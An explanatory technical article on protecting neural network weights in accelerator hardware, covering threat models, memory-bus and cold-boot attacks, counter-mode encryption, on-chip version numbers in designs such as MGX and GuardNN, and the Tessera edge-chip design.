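# Protecting neural network weights in hardware: memory encryption, on-chip cache protection and access obfuscation

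## How an accelerator stores weights and where an attacker can reach them

Hardware protection of neural network weights aims to keep a trained model secret and unaltered while a machine is running it. A neural network computes its output mostly by multiplication and addition, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that arithmetic that are set by training. Someone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. Encrypting the model's file protects it on a disk or while it crosses a network, but a processor has to load the weights into working memory to run the model. In most machines that memory is a separate chip, and someone with physical access to the device can reach the wiring. Engineers have therefore designed circuits that encrypt weights in memory, decrypt them as they enter the processor and check them for tampering. They have also developed ways to disguise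 which parts of memory the processor is reading.

Neural networks usually run on an accelerator, a chip built for their arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind and run most large models in data centres. Phones, cameras and cars contain smaller ones called neural processing units (NPUs).

### One inference, from storage to result

An inference is one run of a trained network on one input. Before an inference, the weights are stored in a file on a disk or flash chip. The host, an ordinary processor with an operating system, reads that file into its main memory and passes the weights to the accelerator. Host and accelerator typically keep their working data in DRAM, a dense, cheap memory on its own die. A plug-in GPU has its own memory, separate from the host's. *SoK* (Potluri and Koushanfar, 2024), a survey of attacks on neural network hardware, describes how software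 copies the input from the host's memory to the GPU's, launches the computation on the GPU and copies the results back. Phones and small boards use one memory for both processors. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026), for example, aims to protect edge devices in which the host and NPU share a single DRAM.

The weights then cross the memory bus, the wires between DRAM and accelerator, normally in 64-byte cache lines. They arrive in the on-chip buffer, which is made of SRAM, a faster memory on the same die as the arithmetic circuits. A layer's weights seldom all fit there, so the accelerator works through them in tiles, loading one piece of the array, using it and loading the next in its place. Each tile goes from the buffer to the arithmetic units. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains that the company's own accelerators, called TPUs, read a number once and pass it through thousands of these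 units, which add up results without returning to memory at each step.

Each layer outputs activations, which are the input to the next layer. They stay in the buffer if there is room. Otherwise the accelerator writes them to off-chip memory and reads them back later. The bus therefore carries both weights, which the chip reads but never changes during inference, and activations, which it keeps rewriting.

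Language models put the heaviest load on this path because they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and read the weights again for each one. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) calculates that a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights moves 140 GB of weights for every token, against less than 1.4 GB of activations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that reading those weights takes 70 milliseconds at a memory speed of 2 TB per second, while the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond. The accelerator therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. A protection that adds memory traffic will slow it down almost in proportion, whereas extra computation may add almost no delay if the chip can do it during the wait.

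The balance between weights and activations depends on how the model is used. A language model keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate values for the text so far, and re-reads it at every step. *BOOST* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1, a large open model, has 670 GB of weights and needs 1 GB of cache for each user with a 32,000-token conversation. With several hundred such users at once, the caches would need as much memory as the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the cache can outgrow the weights when texts are long. A scheme that encrypts only the weights would then leave a large share of the traffic unencrypted, including the data from users' conversations.

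### Why the weights do not stay on the chip

Storing the whole model in the on-chip buffer would remove much of the difficulty, but most models would take up too much chip area. TSMC's *Memory* reports a 2025 SRAM design, in the company's 2-nanometre process, that holds 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, one gigabyte takes about 210 square millimetres. The 140 GB model above would need about 29,000, equivalent to a square 17 centimetres on a side, without counting any space for arithmetic circuits. DRAM is denser, but TSMC says it is roughly ten times slower.

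Actual products show the same gap. Google's TPU 8i, which Vahdat announced in *Our eighth generation TPUs* in April 2026, has 384 MB of SRAM on the die and 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) off it, a ratio of 1 to 750. HBM is DRAM stacked inside the processor's package, so some threat models treat it as trusted. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU also has up to 288 GB of HBM. Google has since added a TPU 8i Max with twice the SRAM, but large models are still far too big to fit in it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Even at four bits each, those 49 billion weights take up about 24 GB, more than sixty times the SRAM of a TPU 8i.

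Small models are an exception because they can fit entirely in on-chip memory. Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler* documents a Google accelerator for small devices with roughly 8 MB of SRAM, and its sample output shows a 4.21 MiB model fitting entirely into the 6.91 MiB available. When a second model shares the chip, only 2.49 MiB of it fits, and the accelerator fetches the other 4.25 MiB from external memory at run time. Fitting on the chip limits a model's exposure to the time of loading, when the software writes it into the SRAM from outside before the first inference.

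### What is worth stealing or spoiling

Weights are an obvious target because stealing them avoids the cost of training, which Potluri and Koushanfar cite as an estimated $100 million or more for GPT-4. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that weights can also retain traces of their training data, so a stolen medical model may expose patients as well as its developer.

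The architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers, is a less valuable secret than the weights. An attacker who has it can train a substitute model or use it as a starting point for recovering the weights. Many attacks recover only the architecture because it is much easier to get. User inputs are a separate asset with a different owner. In a language-model accelerator they remain in the key-value cache, which *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists as confidential alongside the weights and the chip's control data.

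The remaining asset is the correctness of the results, which secrecy does not protect. An inference accelerator does not update its weights, so a single corrupted value stays in place and affects every later answer until somebody notices. Most lists of security goals also include availability, which means keeping the service running, but memory protection can do little for it because a person who can reach the board can also unplug it.

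### Where the attacker stands

A threat model states what an attacker can reach and do, and which parts the defender trusts. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led survey, sorts attacks on accelerators by how much of the hardware remains trustworthy.

In the mildest case, the attacker can reach only the off-chip parts, such as DRAM, the bus and peripherals. Besides reading and altering data, an attacker on the bus can see the address and timing of each transfer, which can reveal a network's architecture even when the contents are unreadable. Memory encryption is meant to defend against this attacker. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) makes the typical assumptions that an attacker can monitor, modify and replay (put back old) data anywhere outside the chip, and that measurements of the chip's power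 use or radio emissions are out of scope.

An attacker who can reach the chip itself can take those measurements. Power draw, electromagnetic emissions and timing all vary with the data being processed, so each can serve as a side channel, leaking information through how a computation behaves. The same attacker may disturb the clock or supply voltage to cause errors, or open the package and probe the circuits. Physical access is not always necessary. Researchers have run power attacks remotely through monitoring software, and from a neighbouring circuit on a rented, shared chip. Encrypting DRAM does not prevent these attacks, because the chip computes on decrypted values. Lee and colleagues nevertheless think fully recovering the weights this way is hard in practice, because the signals from an accelerator's many parallel units obscure one another and the weights are far longer than a 128-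 or 256-bit cryptographic key. They found demonstrations of reading leftover data from on-chip SRAM only on general-purpose processors, and suggest that the attack could possibly extend to accelerators.

The manufacturing chain is the third place in their scheme. Someone involved in designing or fabricating the chip can add a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit that activates only on a rare trigger and so tends to pass ordinary testing. It might leak data or falsify results. Encryption can't protect the weights if the chip itself leaks the key, and nearly all work on memory encryption assumes that the chip has not been tampered with.

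Control of the host's operating system does not fit neatly into any of these places, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a separate layer. It may be the most practical one to attack. The host handles the model before the accelerator does, so an attacker with administrator rights can often read the model there. Naskar recovered every weight of three networks on one shared-memory edge board using only those rights.

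Naskar's threat model gives the attacker control of both the operating system and the board, which is fairly realistic for edge devices. A manufacturer often wants to keep a licensed model from the customer, who owns the hardware and may well administer its software too. One kind of access also tends to lead to the other. Someone with physical access to a machine can try to start it with different software, and a program can use Rowhammer to flip bits in DRAM without anyone touching the board. A defence against only one kind of access is therefore easy to bypass. For example, encrypting all of DRAM stops a probe on the bus from reading the weights, but if the host's processor decrypts any data the operating system requests, a compromised operating system can still get them.

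### Attacks on memory

Three physical attacks on off-chip memory recur throughout the literature.

- *Cold boot.* DRAM does not go blank the instant its power fails, and it holds its contents longer when cold. An attacker with the machine in hand cuts the power and reads what remains, which includes any weights or keys that were in memory in decrypted form.
- *Bus probing.* The attacker places a device called an interposer between a memory module and its socket, or attaches probes to the wires. This reveals data, addresses and the direction of each transfer while the machine runs, and may allow the attacker to change them.
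- *Bit flips.* Here the attacker alters stored data, with electromagnetic pulses, lasers or Rowhammer. *BARE-AI* (2026) traces the exposure of weights to their bulk, which forces them into DRAM. Networks shrug off most random errors, so the attacker has to know which bits to flip, but a handful of well-chosen ones can ruin a model.

*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a cold boot attack on a commercial product, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator for small devices. The stick was attached to a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and the attack read the Pi's memory rather than the stick's. The paper calls this memory SRAM, but it is the Pi's main memory, which is a form of DRAM. Encrypting the model file with Intel's tools did not prevent the attack, because the host has to decrypt the model before passing it to the stick.

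They repeated the attack 100 times on each of six small image classifiers. Every time, they recovered the exact architecture, and they recovered the weights with an error rate of 0.04%. The copies lost at most 0.5% of the originals' accuracy. The researchers estimate that the equipment cost under $10, compared with at least $1,000 for the side-channel and fault attacks they use as a comparison. A copy this close lets an attacker avoid licence fees, and it is also useful because it shares the original's weaknesses. About 98% of the doctored inputs the researchers made to fool one original network also fooled the copy.

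Recovery was very sensitive to temperature, falling from 99.96% to 62% when the temperature rose by twenty degrees. At the higher error rates of older cold-boot experiments, some copies lost as much as 70% of their accuracy. Won and colleagues could repair most of that damage by training the copies further on the original's outputs, without its training data. They left much larger networks for future work. Intel was informed in March 2021 and recommended secure hardware enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor that a low-cost host may not have. In 2026, Naskar recovered weights from a different board without cooling or a loss of power.

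### Ciphers, tags and the need for plaintext

A block cipher uses a secret number, the key, to scramble a fixed-size block of data so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. The readable data is called plaintext and the scrambled data ciphertext. The most common block cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte cache line is four blocks.

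Many memory designs do not feed the weights through the cipher at all. They encrypt something predictable, such as a number derived from the memory address, and use the output as a keystream, a run of random-looking bits. The hardware then combines keystream and data by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. With *M* for the plaintext, *K* for the keystream and *C* for the ciphertext:

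*C* = *M* ⊕ *K*, and *M* = *C* ⊕ *K*

The second equation holds because applying the same *K* twice cancels it. The equation also means that if an attacker flips one bit of *C* in memory, the same bit of *M* comes out flipped, with no sign of the change. A message authentication code (MAC) lets the chip detect such changes. It is a short tag that the chip computes from the data and a secret key and stores with the data. When the chip reads the data back, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. An attacker without the key cannot produce a tag that matches altered data.

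The arithmetic units still cannot work on weights encrypted this way. If a weight of 3 is encrypted with a keystream of 5, memory holds a 6, because 0011 ⊕ 0101 is 0110 in binary. Multiplying that 6 by an input of 2 gives 12, and removing the keystream then gives 9 (1100 ⊕ 0101 is 1001), but the right answer is 6. Some special forms of encryption do permit arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and Won and colleagues mention computing on an encrypted model as a possible defence, though a slower one. An ordinary accelerator needs the plaintext, so the designer has to choose where to decrypt the weights. With the Neural Compute Stick, the plaintext appeared in the host's DRAM. If the weights are decrypted at the edge of the accelerator chip instead, DRAM and the bus carry only ciphertext, and an attacker who wants the weights themselves has to get them from the on-chip buffer or the arithmetic units.

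## Encrypting weights in off-chip memory

Whether a chip can decrypt weights as fast as they arrive from DRAM depends on when the cipher can start, how fast it runs and how much extra data the chip has to fetch.

### Direct encryption and counter mode

In direct encryption, the chip applies a block cipher to the data itself, encrypting each cache line before writing it to DRAM and decrypting it after reading it back. Decryption can't start until the ciphertext arrives, so the cipher's delay is added to the memory's own. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, simulated a GPU in which the cipher takes 20 clock cycles per cache line, which direct encryption adds to every read.

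Encrypting all of memory with one key turns equal data into equal ciphertext, so someone watching the bus can see where values repeat, though they can't read them. Server processors use AES-XTS, a deterministic mode that mixes in the memory address, so a repeat is visible only when the same data is written to the same address again.

Most accelerator designs in the research literature use a keystream instead, in a scheme called counter-mode encryption (AES-CTR). The number that the chip encrypts to make the keystream combines the memory address with a version number:

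*C* = *P* ⊕ AES(*K*, address ∥ version number)

Here *P* is the plaintext, *C* the ciphertext and *K* the secret key. The output of AES is the keystream. The symbol ∥ means the two numbers are joined end to end. The version number counts how many times the chip has written to that block of memory.

If the chip has already written a block at address 800 four times, the block's version number is 4. To write new data there, the chip raises the number to 5, runs AES on the pair (800, 5), XORs the output with the data and sends the result to DRAM. To read the block later, it requests address 800 and runs AES on (800, 5) again without waiting for the reply. The same input and key give the same keystream, so when the ciphertext arrives, the chip only has to XOR it with the keystream, which takes almost no time. Since AES runs in the encrypting direction both times, one engine can serve reads and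 writes, an advantage that *SeDA* (2025) also lists. A 64-byte cache line needs four such runs, each with its own address.

The version number doesn't have to be secret, because an attacker who knows it still lacks the key. But it must never repeat for the same address.

### Why a keystream must never repeat

Suppose the chip encrypts two values, *P*₁ and *P*₂, with the same keystream *S*. An attacker who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream:

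*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = (*P*₁ ⊕ *S*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *S*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

Suppose the same keystream, 0101, encrypts two values, 3 (0011) and 10 (1010). Memory then holds 0110 and 1111. XORing these ciphertexts gives 1001, which is also the XOR of 3 and 10, so an attacker learns which bits differ between the values but not the values themselves. If the second value is 0 instead of 10, its ciphertext is the keystream itself, 0101, and XORing that with 0110 gives the first value, 0011.

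Neural networks contain many zeros, because developers often prune a network by setting its least useful weights to zero, and many layers replace every negative activation with zero. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* shows that these zeros make it unsafe to save AES capacity by running the cipher once per memory block and using the same 16 bytes of keystream for every 16-byte piece of it. If all-zero pieces are the most common, the most frequent ciphertext is probably the keystream itself, which an attacker can use to decrypt the rest of the block.

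The same leak can happen over time. If the chip stores one user's activations at an address and then another user's at the same address without changing the version number, anyone who recorded the bus both times has two ciphertexts encrypted with the same keystream, whatever the key length. To prevent this, the chip has to track how many times it has written to each block of memory.

### Engine speed and counter traffic

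A general-purpose processor cannot predict those counts, because a program may write to any address at any time. It therefore stores the version numbers in DRAM and keeps recently used ones in a small on-chip counter cache. SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs, keeps a 56-bit version number for each 64-byte block, which adds 11% to storage and memory traffic, according to *MGX*, a study of memory protection for accelerators (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022). The processor must also verify the stored numbers, since an attacker who restored an old one could make the chip repeat a keystream on its next write. Verification uses a tree of authentication codes, which adds more traffic. The slowdown on processors is still fairly small. Zuo and colleagues cite about 5% for counter mode.

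An early result suggested that accelerators could encrypt off-chip memory without slowing down much. In *A Secure Encryption Scheme for Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2019) proposed COSA, a counter-mode encryption design. In simulation, it ran more than three times as fast as direct encryption and only 13% slower than no encryption.

The 2020 study, by much of the same team and on the same simulator, had very different results. It modelled an NVIDIA GTX 480, a graphics card from 2010, multiplying matrices. Encryption cut the number of instructions completed per clock cycle (IPC) by 45% to 54%, and counter mode had no general advantage over direct encryption. Zuo and colleagues attribute these results to the speed of the encryption engines. They gave each of the GPU's six memory controllers one 8 GB/s engine, for a total of 48 GB/s, while the memory bus carries more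 than 160 GB/s. In an ordinary processor, the engine and the bus have similar speeds.

Counter mode starts the cipher sooner but needs just as many cipher operations per byte, so it can't make up for a shortage of encryption engines. The two studies are compatible if the cipher's delay was the main limit in the COSA simulation and its throughput was the main limit in the later one, which seems the most likely explanation.

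The number of engines was also the researchers' own assumption. They argue that adding more would take far too much area and power, since one engine usually takes over 1 square millimetre of chip and hundreds or thousands of milliwatts. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) reach the opposite conclusion in *GuardNN*, an accelerator design with built-in memory encryption, because their engine is only 0.0031 square millimetres. They calculate that 344 of these could match the 34 GB/s memory speed of Google's first TPU for 0.3% more area and 1.8% more power. At that density, 160 GB/s of encryption would take about 4 square millimetres, while Zuo and colleagues put GPU dies at 90 to 600 square millimetres. Small devices have less room but also slower memory. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* lists a fast AES engine of 78,800 logic gates that produces 16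 bytes per clock cycle. At 1 GHz that is 16 GB/s, more than the 10 GB/s memory speed of the edge accelerator in the same paper.

Counter traffic is harder to remove because accelerators lack memory bandwidth most. Zuo and colleagues tried counter caches of 24, 96, 384 and 1,536 KB. Counter mode was slower than direct encryption with the three smaller caches. The largest improved instructions per cycle (IPC) by 15%, but it was twice the size of the GPU's second-level cache.

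In simulations of three complete image classifiers with a 48 KB counter cache, fetching and storing counters added 31% to 35% to the number of memory accesses. If every cache miss causes at least one extra access, the hit rate was at least about two-thirds. Fetching each line of counters just once would have added only about 6%, because a 128-byte line holds sixteen of these 8-byte counters. With either form of encryption, IPC fell by 30% to 38% and inference took 39% to 60% longer.

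Caches help when a program soon reuses the same data. An accelerator streams through a layer's weights and typically doesn't need them again until the next inference. By then, newer counters have replaced those weights' counters in the cache. Hua and colleagues note that a larger cache brings little benefit until it is big enough to hold counters from one layer to the next.

One remedy is to make each counter cover more data. Accelerators move data in large pieces, so the blocks within a piece have usually been written the same number of times. Blocks that share a counter still get different keystreams because their addresses differ. In *Tunable Memory Protection for Secure Neural Processing Units* (2022), Lee, Na and colleagues simulated a small NPU and found that one counter per 512 bytes caused 21.8% as many cache misses as one per 64 bytes. Protection designed for processors slowed their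 NPU by 21.5% on average across 14 networks. Several changes, including counters that cover more data, cut the slowdown to 5.1%, though most of the gain came from a smaller verification tree.

SEAL, the design Zuo and colleagues propose in the 2020 paper, drops the counter cache. It stores each 8-byte counter beside its 128 bytes of data, on an additional DRAM chip in the memory module, much as server memory stores error-correcting codes. A single access then fetches both. But the GPU receives the counter only when the data arrives, so it cannot begin the decryption work early, as counter mode normally allows. The tradeoff is reasonable because a GPU can switch to other work while it waits.

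The complete SEAL design ran within 5% to 7% of the speed of an unprotected GPU. Most of the recovered performance came from leaving about half the weights unencrypted, and storing the counters with the data added about 7% in IPC. The 2021 conference version, *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* by Zuo, Hua and colleagues, presents the partial encryption alone as its main contribution.

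### Computing version numbers on the chip

During inference, an accelerator that tracks which input and layer it is processing can calculate version numbers instead of storing them, because the software that prepares the network usually fixes the order of memory operations in advance. The chip writes the weights only once, when it loads the model, and writes each layer's activations a known number of times.

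The earliest version of this scheme is in *MgX*, an April 2020 draft by Hua, Umar and colleagues. It requires a new version number for each write to an address, because reusing one would leak information about the encrypted data. A read must then use the number from the latest write to that address, or the data will decrypt to nonsense.

The design needs two counters on the chip. One supplies the version number for all the weights and goes up when the chip loads a new model. The other goes up with each new input, and combining it with the layer number gives the version number for activations. The version numbers for the first input to a three-layer network are listed below, where "1.2" means input 1, position 2.

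| Layer | Reads its weights with | Reads its input with | Writes its output with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Each layer reads its input with the version number that the previous layer used to write it. Layer 3 may write its output to the same address that held the input to layer 1, but the keystream is new because the version number is now 1.4 instead of 1.1. For the network's second input, the numbers run from 2.1 to 2.4. The weights stay at version 1, so their keystream is the same on every read. This is harmless because that keystream encrypts only one set of data. Loading a different model raises the weights' version number to 2.

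Tiling makes the scheme slightly more complicated. Suppose layer 2 is too big for the on-chip buffer and computes its output in two passes, writing partial sums to DRAM after the first and reading them back for the second. Because it writes to the same addresses twice, it needs two version numbers. In the 2022 version of MGX, the program that controls the accelerator increments the version number at each write. If the number was *n* when the layer began, the partial sums get *n* + 1 and the final output gets *n* + 2, which layer 3 uses to read that output. The chip stores one 8-byte version number for each layer's activations and one for all the weights, so a network of 127 layers needs 1 KB.

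The version numbers never leave the chip, so an attacker cannot replace them with old ones, and the verification tree becomes unnecessary. But security now also depends on the control program. If a scheduling error makes the program use a number twice for the same address, it exposes data even if the cipher works correctly. MGX therefore runs the program on a trusted processor inside the accelerator and relies on a secure area of the host to supply the program.

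GuardNN, from the same group, removes the need to trust the host. The accelerator always encrypts with version numbers from its own counts of models, inputs and activation writes, while the host supplies the version numbers for reads. A malicious host can supply a wrong number, which makes the accelerator decrypt the data to nonsense but never causes it to repeat a keystream. In the three-layer example, the host could ruin the result of layer 2 by supplying the wrong number for its input, but it would not learn the weights or the activations. The user needs GuardNN's optional integrity checks to detect the error.

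GuardNN also keeps the host from seeing the weights as they load. The model's owner and the accelerator first agree on a session key, using a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The owner sends the weights encrypted under the session key, and the accelerator decrypts them internally and re-encrypts them for its DRAM. Each session uses a new memory key because the counters restart at zero and would otherwise repeat old keystreams.

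Other researchers have applied the idea more loosely. *SoftVN* (2022) lets software on a processor supply version numbers for large, regularly accessed data structures. In *Efficient Memory Encryption for Neural Network Accelerators*, a short proposal without measurements, Stoian, Aimoniotis and colleagues suggest keeping one counter per array, so that bookkeeping grows with the number of arrays and not their size.

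### Reported overheads

Hua and colleagues tested MGX only in simulation, on a server accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU and a smaller edge accelerator modelled on a Samsung NPU. Their figures include the overhead of tamper checks. Across six networks, processor-style protection increased memory traffic during inference by about 36%, compared with 2.4% for MGX. Averaged over inference and training, processor-style protection slowed the server design by 24% and the edge design by 32%. MGX slowed inference by 3.2% and training, in which the weights do change but on a fixed schedule, by 4.7%.

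On-chip version numbers account for much of the saving. Alone, they reduced the inference slowdown to 8%. The rest of the saving came from using one authentication code per 512 bytes instead of one per 64 bytes. The 2020 draft reported overheads below 1%, but those figures were for a different accelerator and four image classifiers. The 2022 results cover a wider range of networks.

GuardNN's designers also built a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, by adding encryption to an existing open-source accelerator. It encrypted data but did not check for tampering. On four image classifiers, in eight configurations, it was 0.2% to 3.1% slower than the original accelerator. Hua and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to the limited speed of the prototype's three AES engines, and adding a fourth reduced the worst case to 1.9%. Importing the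 weights, which happens once per session, took 2 to 43 milliseconds.

In simulation, tamper checks raised memory traffic by 2.4%, compared with 35.3% for processor-style protection. The paper's text gives the average inference slowdown as 1.05%, but this appears to be a misprint for a ratio of 1.05, or 5%, since its comparison table lists 1.05 times for one of the networks. If the figure for encryption alone is also read as a ratio, encryption slowed inference by about 4% in simulation, close to the FPGA results.

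The FPGA prototype is good evidence that the scheme works and that generating the numbers takes little time. It is weaker evidence about large accelerators, because it runs at 200 MHz and the simulated server chip has a small fraction of the memory bandwidth of a current data-centre GPU. The number of AES engines would have to grow with that bandwidth, but the saving in counter traffic should still apply.

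### Where writes are harder to predict

These schemes work even when reads are irregular, because only writes change a version number. Some large language models, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, choose a different subset of their weights for each token. The chip can't predict which weights it will read, but it can use the same version number for all of them.

Dynamic pruning is harder to handle because it skips calculations that a particular input makes unnecessary, so the chip may omit some scheduled writes. The 2020 draft argues that this is safe because a skipped write leaves a version number unused, which cannot cause a keystream to repeat. Decryption also works as long as the chip never tries to read the skipped data. Hua and colleagues checked this by emulating the encryption in software with several pruning methods.

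Dynamic pruning weakens the secrecy of the input. GuardNN's designers claim that its memory accesses and timing reveal nothing about the data, but only for networks without dynamic pruning. In the 2020 tests, one method of skipping zeros made between 1.94 million and 2.24 million activation accesses per image, depending on the image, and an observer can count those accesses without decrypting anything.

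The key-value cache of a language model is harder still. It grows with each token, and the length of a conversation isn't known in advance. The difficulty comes from reusing memory; growth alone would be manageable, since each new entry goes to a fresh location. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, divides the cache into blocks that typically hold 16 tokens. It does not overwrite a finished block while that block is in use, but it later gives the space to other conversations. The blocks have fixed addresses, so two users' data will eventually occupy the same memory. If the version number did not change in between, their ciphertexts would share a keystream.

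The chip can't work out the right version number here from a layer number and an input count, because the order in which blocks become free depends on all the users' activity. It would need to assign a new number each time a block is reassigned and store it for later reads. A conversation of 32,000 tokens takes up 2,000 blocks, which need 16 KB of version numbers at 8 bytes each. Three hundred such conversations would need about 5 MB. A data-centre chip could hold that, but it is thousands of times more than MGX uses for a 127-layer network. GuardNN's approach might suit this case better. The accelerator would number its own writes, and the host, which already keeps a record of every block, would supply the numbers for reads. Neither design's published tests include a model that generates text, so the reported overheads do not cover this extra work.

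## Decrypting each cache line as it enters the chip

Tessera, which Naskar published in April 2026, is a reference design for edge chips whose host and NPU share one DRAM. The weights stay encrypted in that DRAM, and an engine beside the NPU decrypts each 64-byte cache line as it enters the chip. No chip contains this engine yet, so the evidence for it comes from calculations and measurements on existing hardware.

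### Reading a model out of shared memory

Naskar recovered three complete networks from the shared DRAM of a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for edge devices. They were two image classifiers (ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2) and a small language model (DistilBERT-Tiny). The attacking program had administrator (root) rights, and it located and read the weights without exploiting a software flaw.

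Root access may not be enough to read physical memory directly on every Jetson, because Linux has an option that stops programs from doing so. NVIDIA's *Linux Security Hardening*, a guide to the company's software for cars, lists the option as enabled to prevent such reads. The 5.x releases of the Jetson software appear to have the same restriction, since NVIDIA's *PCIe Endpoint Mode* tells developers who need this access to rebuild the kernel, the core of the operating system. Naskar does not state which release the Xavier was running. Anyone who can install a modified kernel can remove the restriction, so it protects weights mainly on devices that accept only software signed by the manufacturer.

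Encrypting the DRAM would not have stopped the attack either. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*, the newer Orin and Thor boards encrypt DRAM by default, and the memory controller decrypts data for whichever part of the chip requests it. Tessera therefore gives the decryption key only to an engine on the NPU's side of the chip.

### Delivering the key to one device

The manufacturer gives each device its own pair of RSA keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The manufacturer puts the public key in a certificate and stores the private key in fuses on the chip. Only a secure enclave, an isolated processor on the same die, can read the private key.

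The model's developer picks a random 256-bit AES key, encrypts the weights with it in counter mode and then encrypts the AES key itself for one particular device:

*B* = RSA(device's public key, *k* ∥ *H*)

Here *k* is the AES key, and *H* is a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the certificate with which the developer signs the application. The host's operating system passes the package *B* to the enclave but cannot open it. The enclave decrypts the package and checks that the application requesting the model carries the matching signature. If it does, the enclave writes *k* into the decryption engine over wires that the host's processor cannot reach; otherwise, it does not load the model. The AES key never appears in DRAM, and another device cannot decrypt a copy of the package because it has a different private key.

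An older version of the application with a known security flaw could still pass the signature check, because *H* identifies the developer's certificate and not the exact code. The enclave also needs a trustworthy way to identify the calling application, since an attacker may control the device's operating system. Naskar relies on secure boot (which lets a device start only approved software) and attestation for this, but doesn't work out the details.

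### One cache line, step by step

Suppose the NPU needs the 64 bytes at physical address 6,400. It sends a read request over the chip's internal bus, and the decryption engine, which sits between the DRAM controller and the NPU, reads the address as the request passes. The engine divides the address by 64 to get the line number, 100, and joins this to a nonce, a 96-bit number that is different for each model, to form the counter. This takes one clock cycle.

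As in other counter-mode designs, AES produces the keystream while the DRAM read is still in progress. Once the ciphertext arrives, the XOR takes one or two more cycles, and the engine writes the plaintext into the NPU's SRAM. The NPU can request lines in any order because each line's counter depends only on that line's address.

The counter doesn't include a version number, so Tessera can protect only the weights. Activations that overflow into DRAM would reuse a keystream with every new input. An updated model also needs a new nonce or key.

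The plaintext in SRAM needs a separate barrier. Tessera uses the chip's system memory management unit (SMMU), a circuit that controls which components can access which addresses. Every request carries a number identifying its sender, and the SMMU lets only the NPU's requests through to the protected SRAM. An attempted read by the host's processor or another device causes a bus error. Arm's TrustZone divides the chip into a normal and a secure world, and only software in the secure world can change these rules. Naskar acknowledges that attackers have bypassed similar barriers through configuration mistakes and firmware flaws. Where the hardware permits, the design also tags the plaintext, and the internal bus checks the tag on later accesses.

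The NPU itself is a further risk because it can read the plaintext and writes results to shared memory. An operating system that could give the NPU arbitrary instructions might make it write out the weights as though they were results. Tessera relies on the signature check to keep unapproved applications from using the key, and Naskar describes no check on the instructions themselves. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which runs language models inside TrustZone, does treat tampering with the NPU's jobs as a threat, and it launches protected jobs from a small driver in the secure world.

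### Clearing the NPU between tasks

An operating system may interrupt one program's inference to let another program use the NPU. Without precautions, the second program could read the decrypted weights that the first left in the SRAM and copy them into its own output.

Before such a switch, Tessera stops the NPU from requesting more data and lets any transfers in progress finish. A dedicated circuit then overwrites the SRAM with zeros and clears the key from the decryption engine. When the first program resumes, the enclave supplies the key again, and the NPU repeats the tile it was working on. Naskar calculates that the whole process would take 5.4 to 9.8 microseconds for SRAMs of 2 to 4 MB, compared with at least 100 microseconds for an ordinary switch between programs.

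The hardware does the erasing so that a compromised operating system cannot skip or delay it. But the operating system's scheduler still has to be made to work with this procedure, according to the paper. To protect against the attacker in the threat model, a finished chip would have to detect the task switch itself or block the next task until the erasure is complete.

### What the speed and cost figures rest on

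Naskar measured the time to generate 64 bytes of keystream and the time to fetch one cache line from DRAM on three machines. The other two columns below were calculated from a model and are percentages of unencrypted throughput.

| Machine | Keystream, measured | Memory latency, measured | Decrypting after arrival, modelled | Tessera, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i9-12900H | 4.2 ns | 71.6 ns | 94.4% | 98.5% |
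| Jetson AGX Xavier | 16.8 ns | 43.2 ns | 72.0% | 98.5% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 12.1 ns | 38.7 ns | 76.2% | 98.5% |

The keystream was ready before the data on all three machines, with at least 26 ns to spare. However, both measurements came from the host's processor, using encryption software instead of a dedicated engine and testing the processor's memory latency instead of an NPU's. A dedicated engine might be slower than the Intel figure. AES-256 has 14 rounds, so an engine that completes one round per clock cycle would take about 20 ns at 700 MHz, one of the speeds that Naskar considers. That is still only about half the shortest memory latency in the table, so the keystream should be ready in time.

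The throughput figures are weaker evidence. Tessera's figure is 98.5% on every machine because it comes from one assumption, that the XOR adds two clock cycles to every burst of 128 transfers (128 ÷ 130). In the model for decrypting after arrival, the engine stalls the memory bus while it works on each line. But real accelerators have many reads in progress at once, and a pipelined engine can start on one line before finishing the previous one. Tessera's advantage over direct decryption is therefore probably much smaller than the table suggests.

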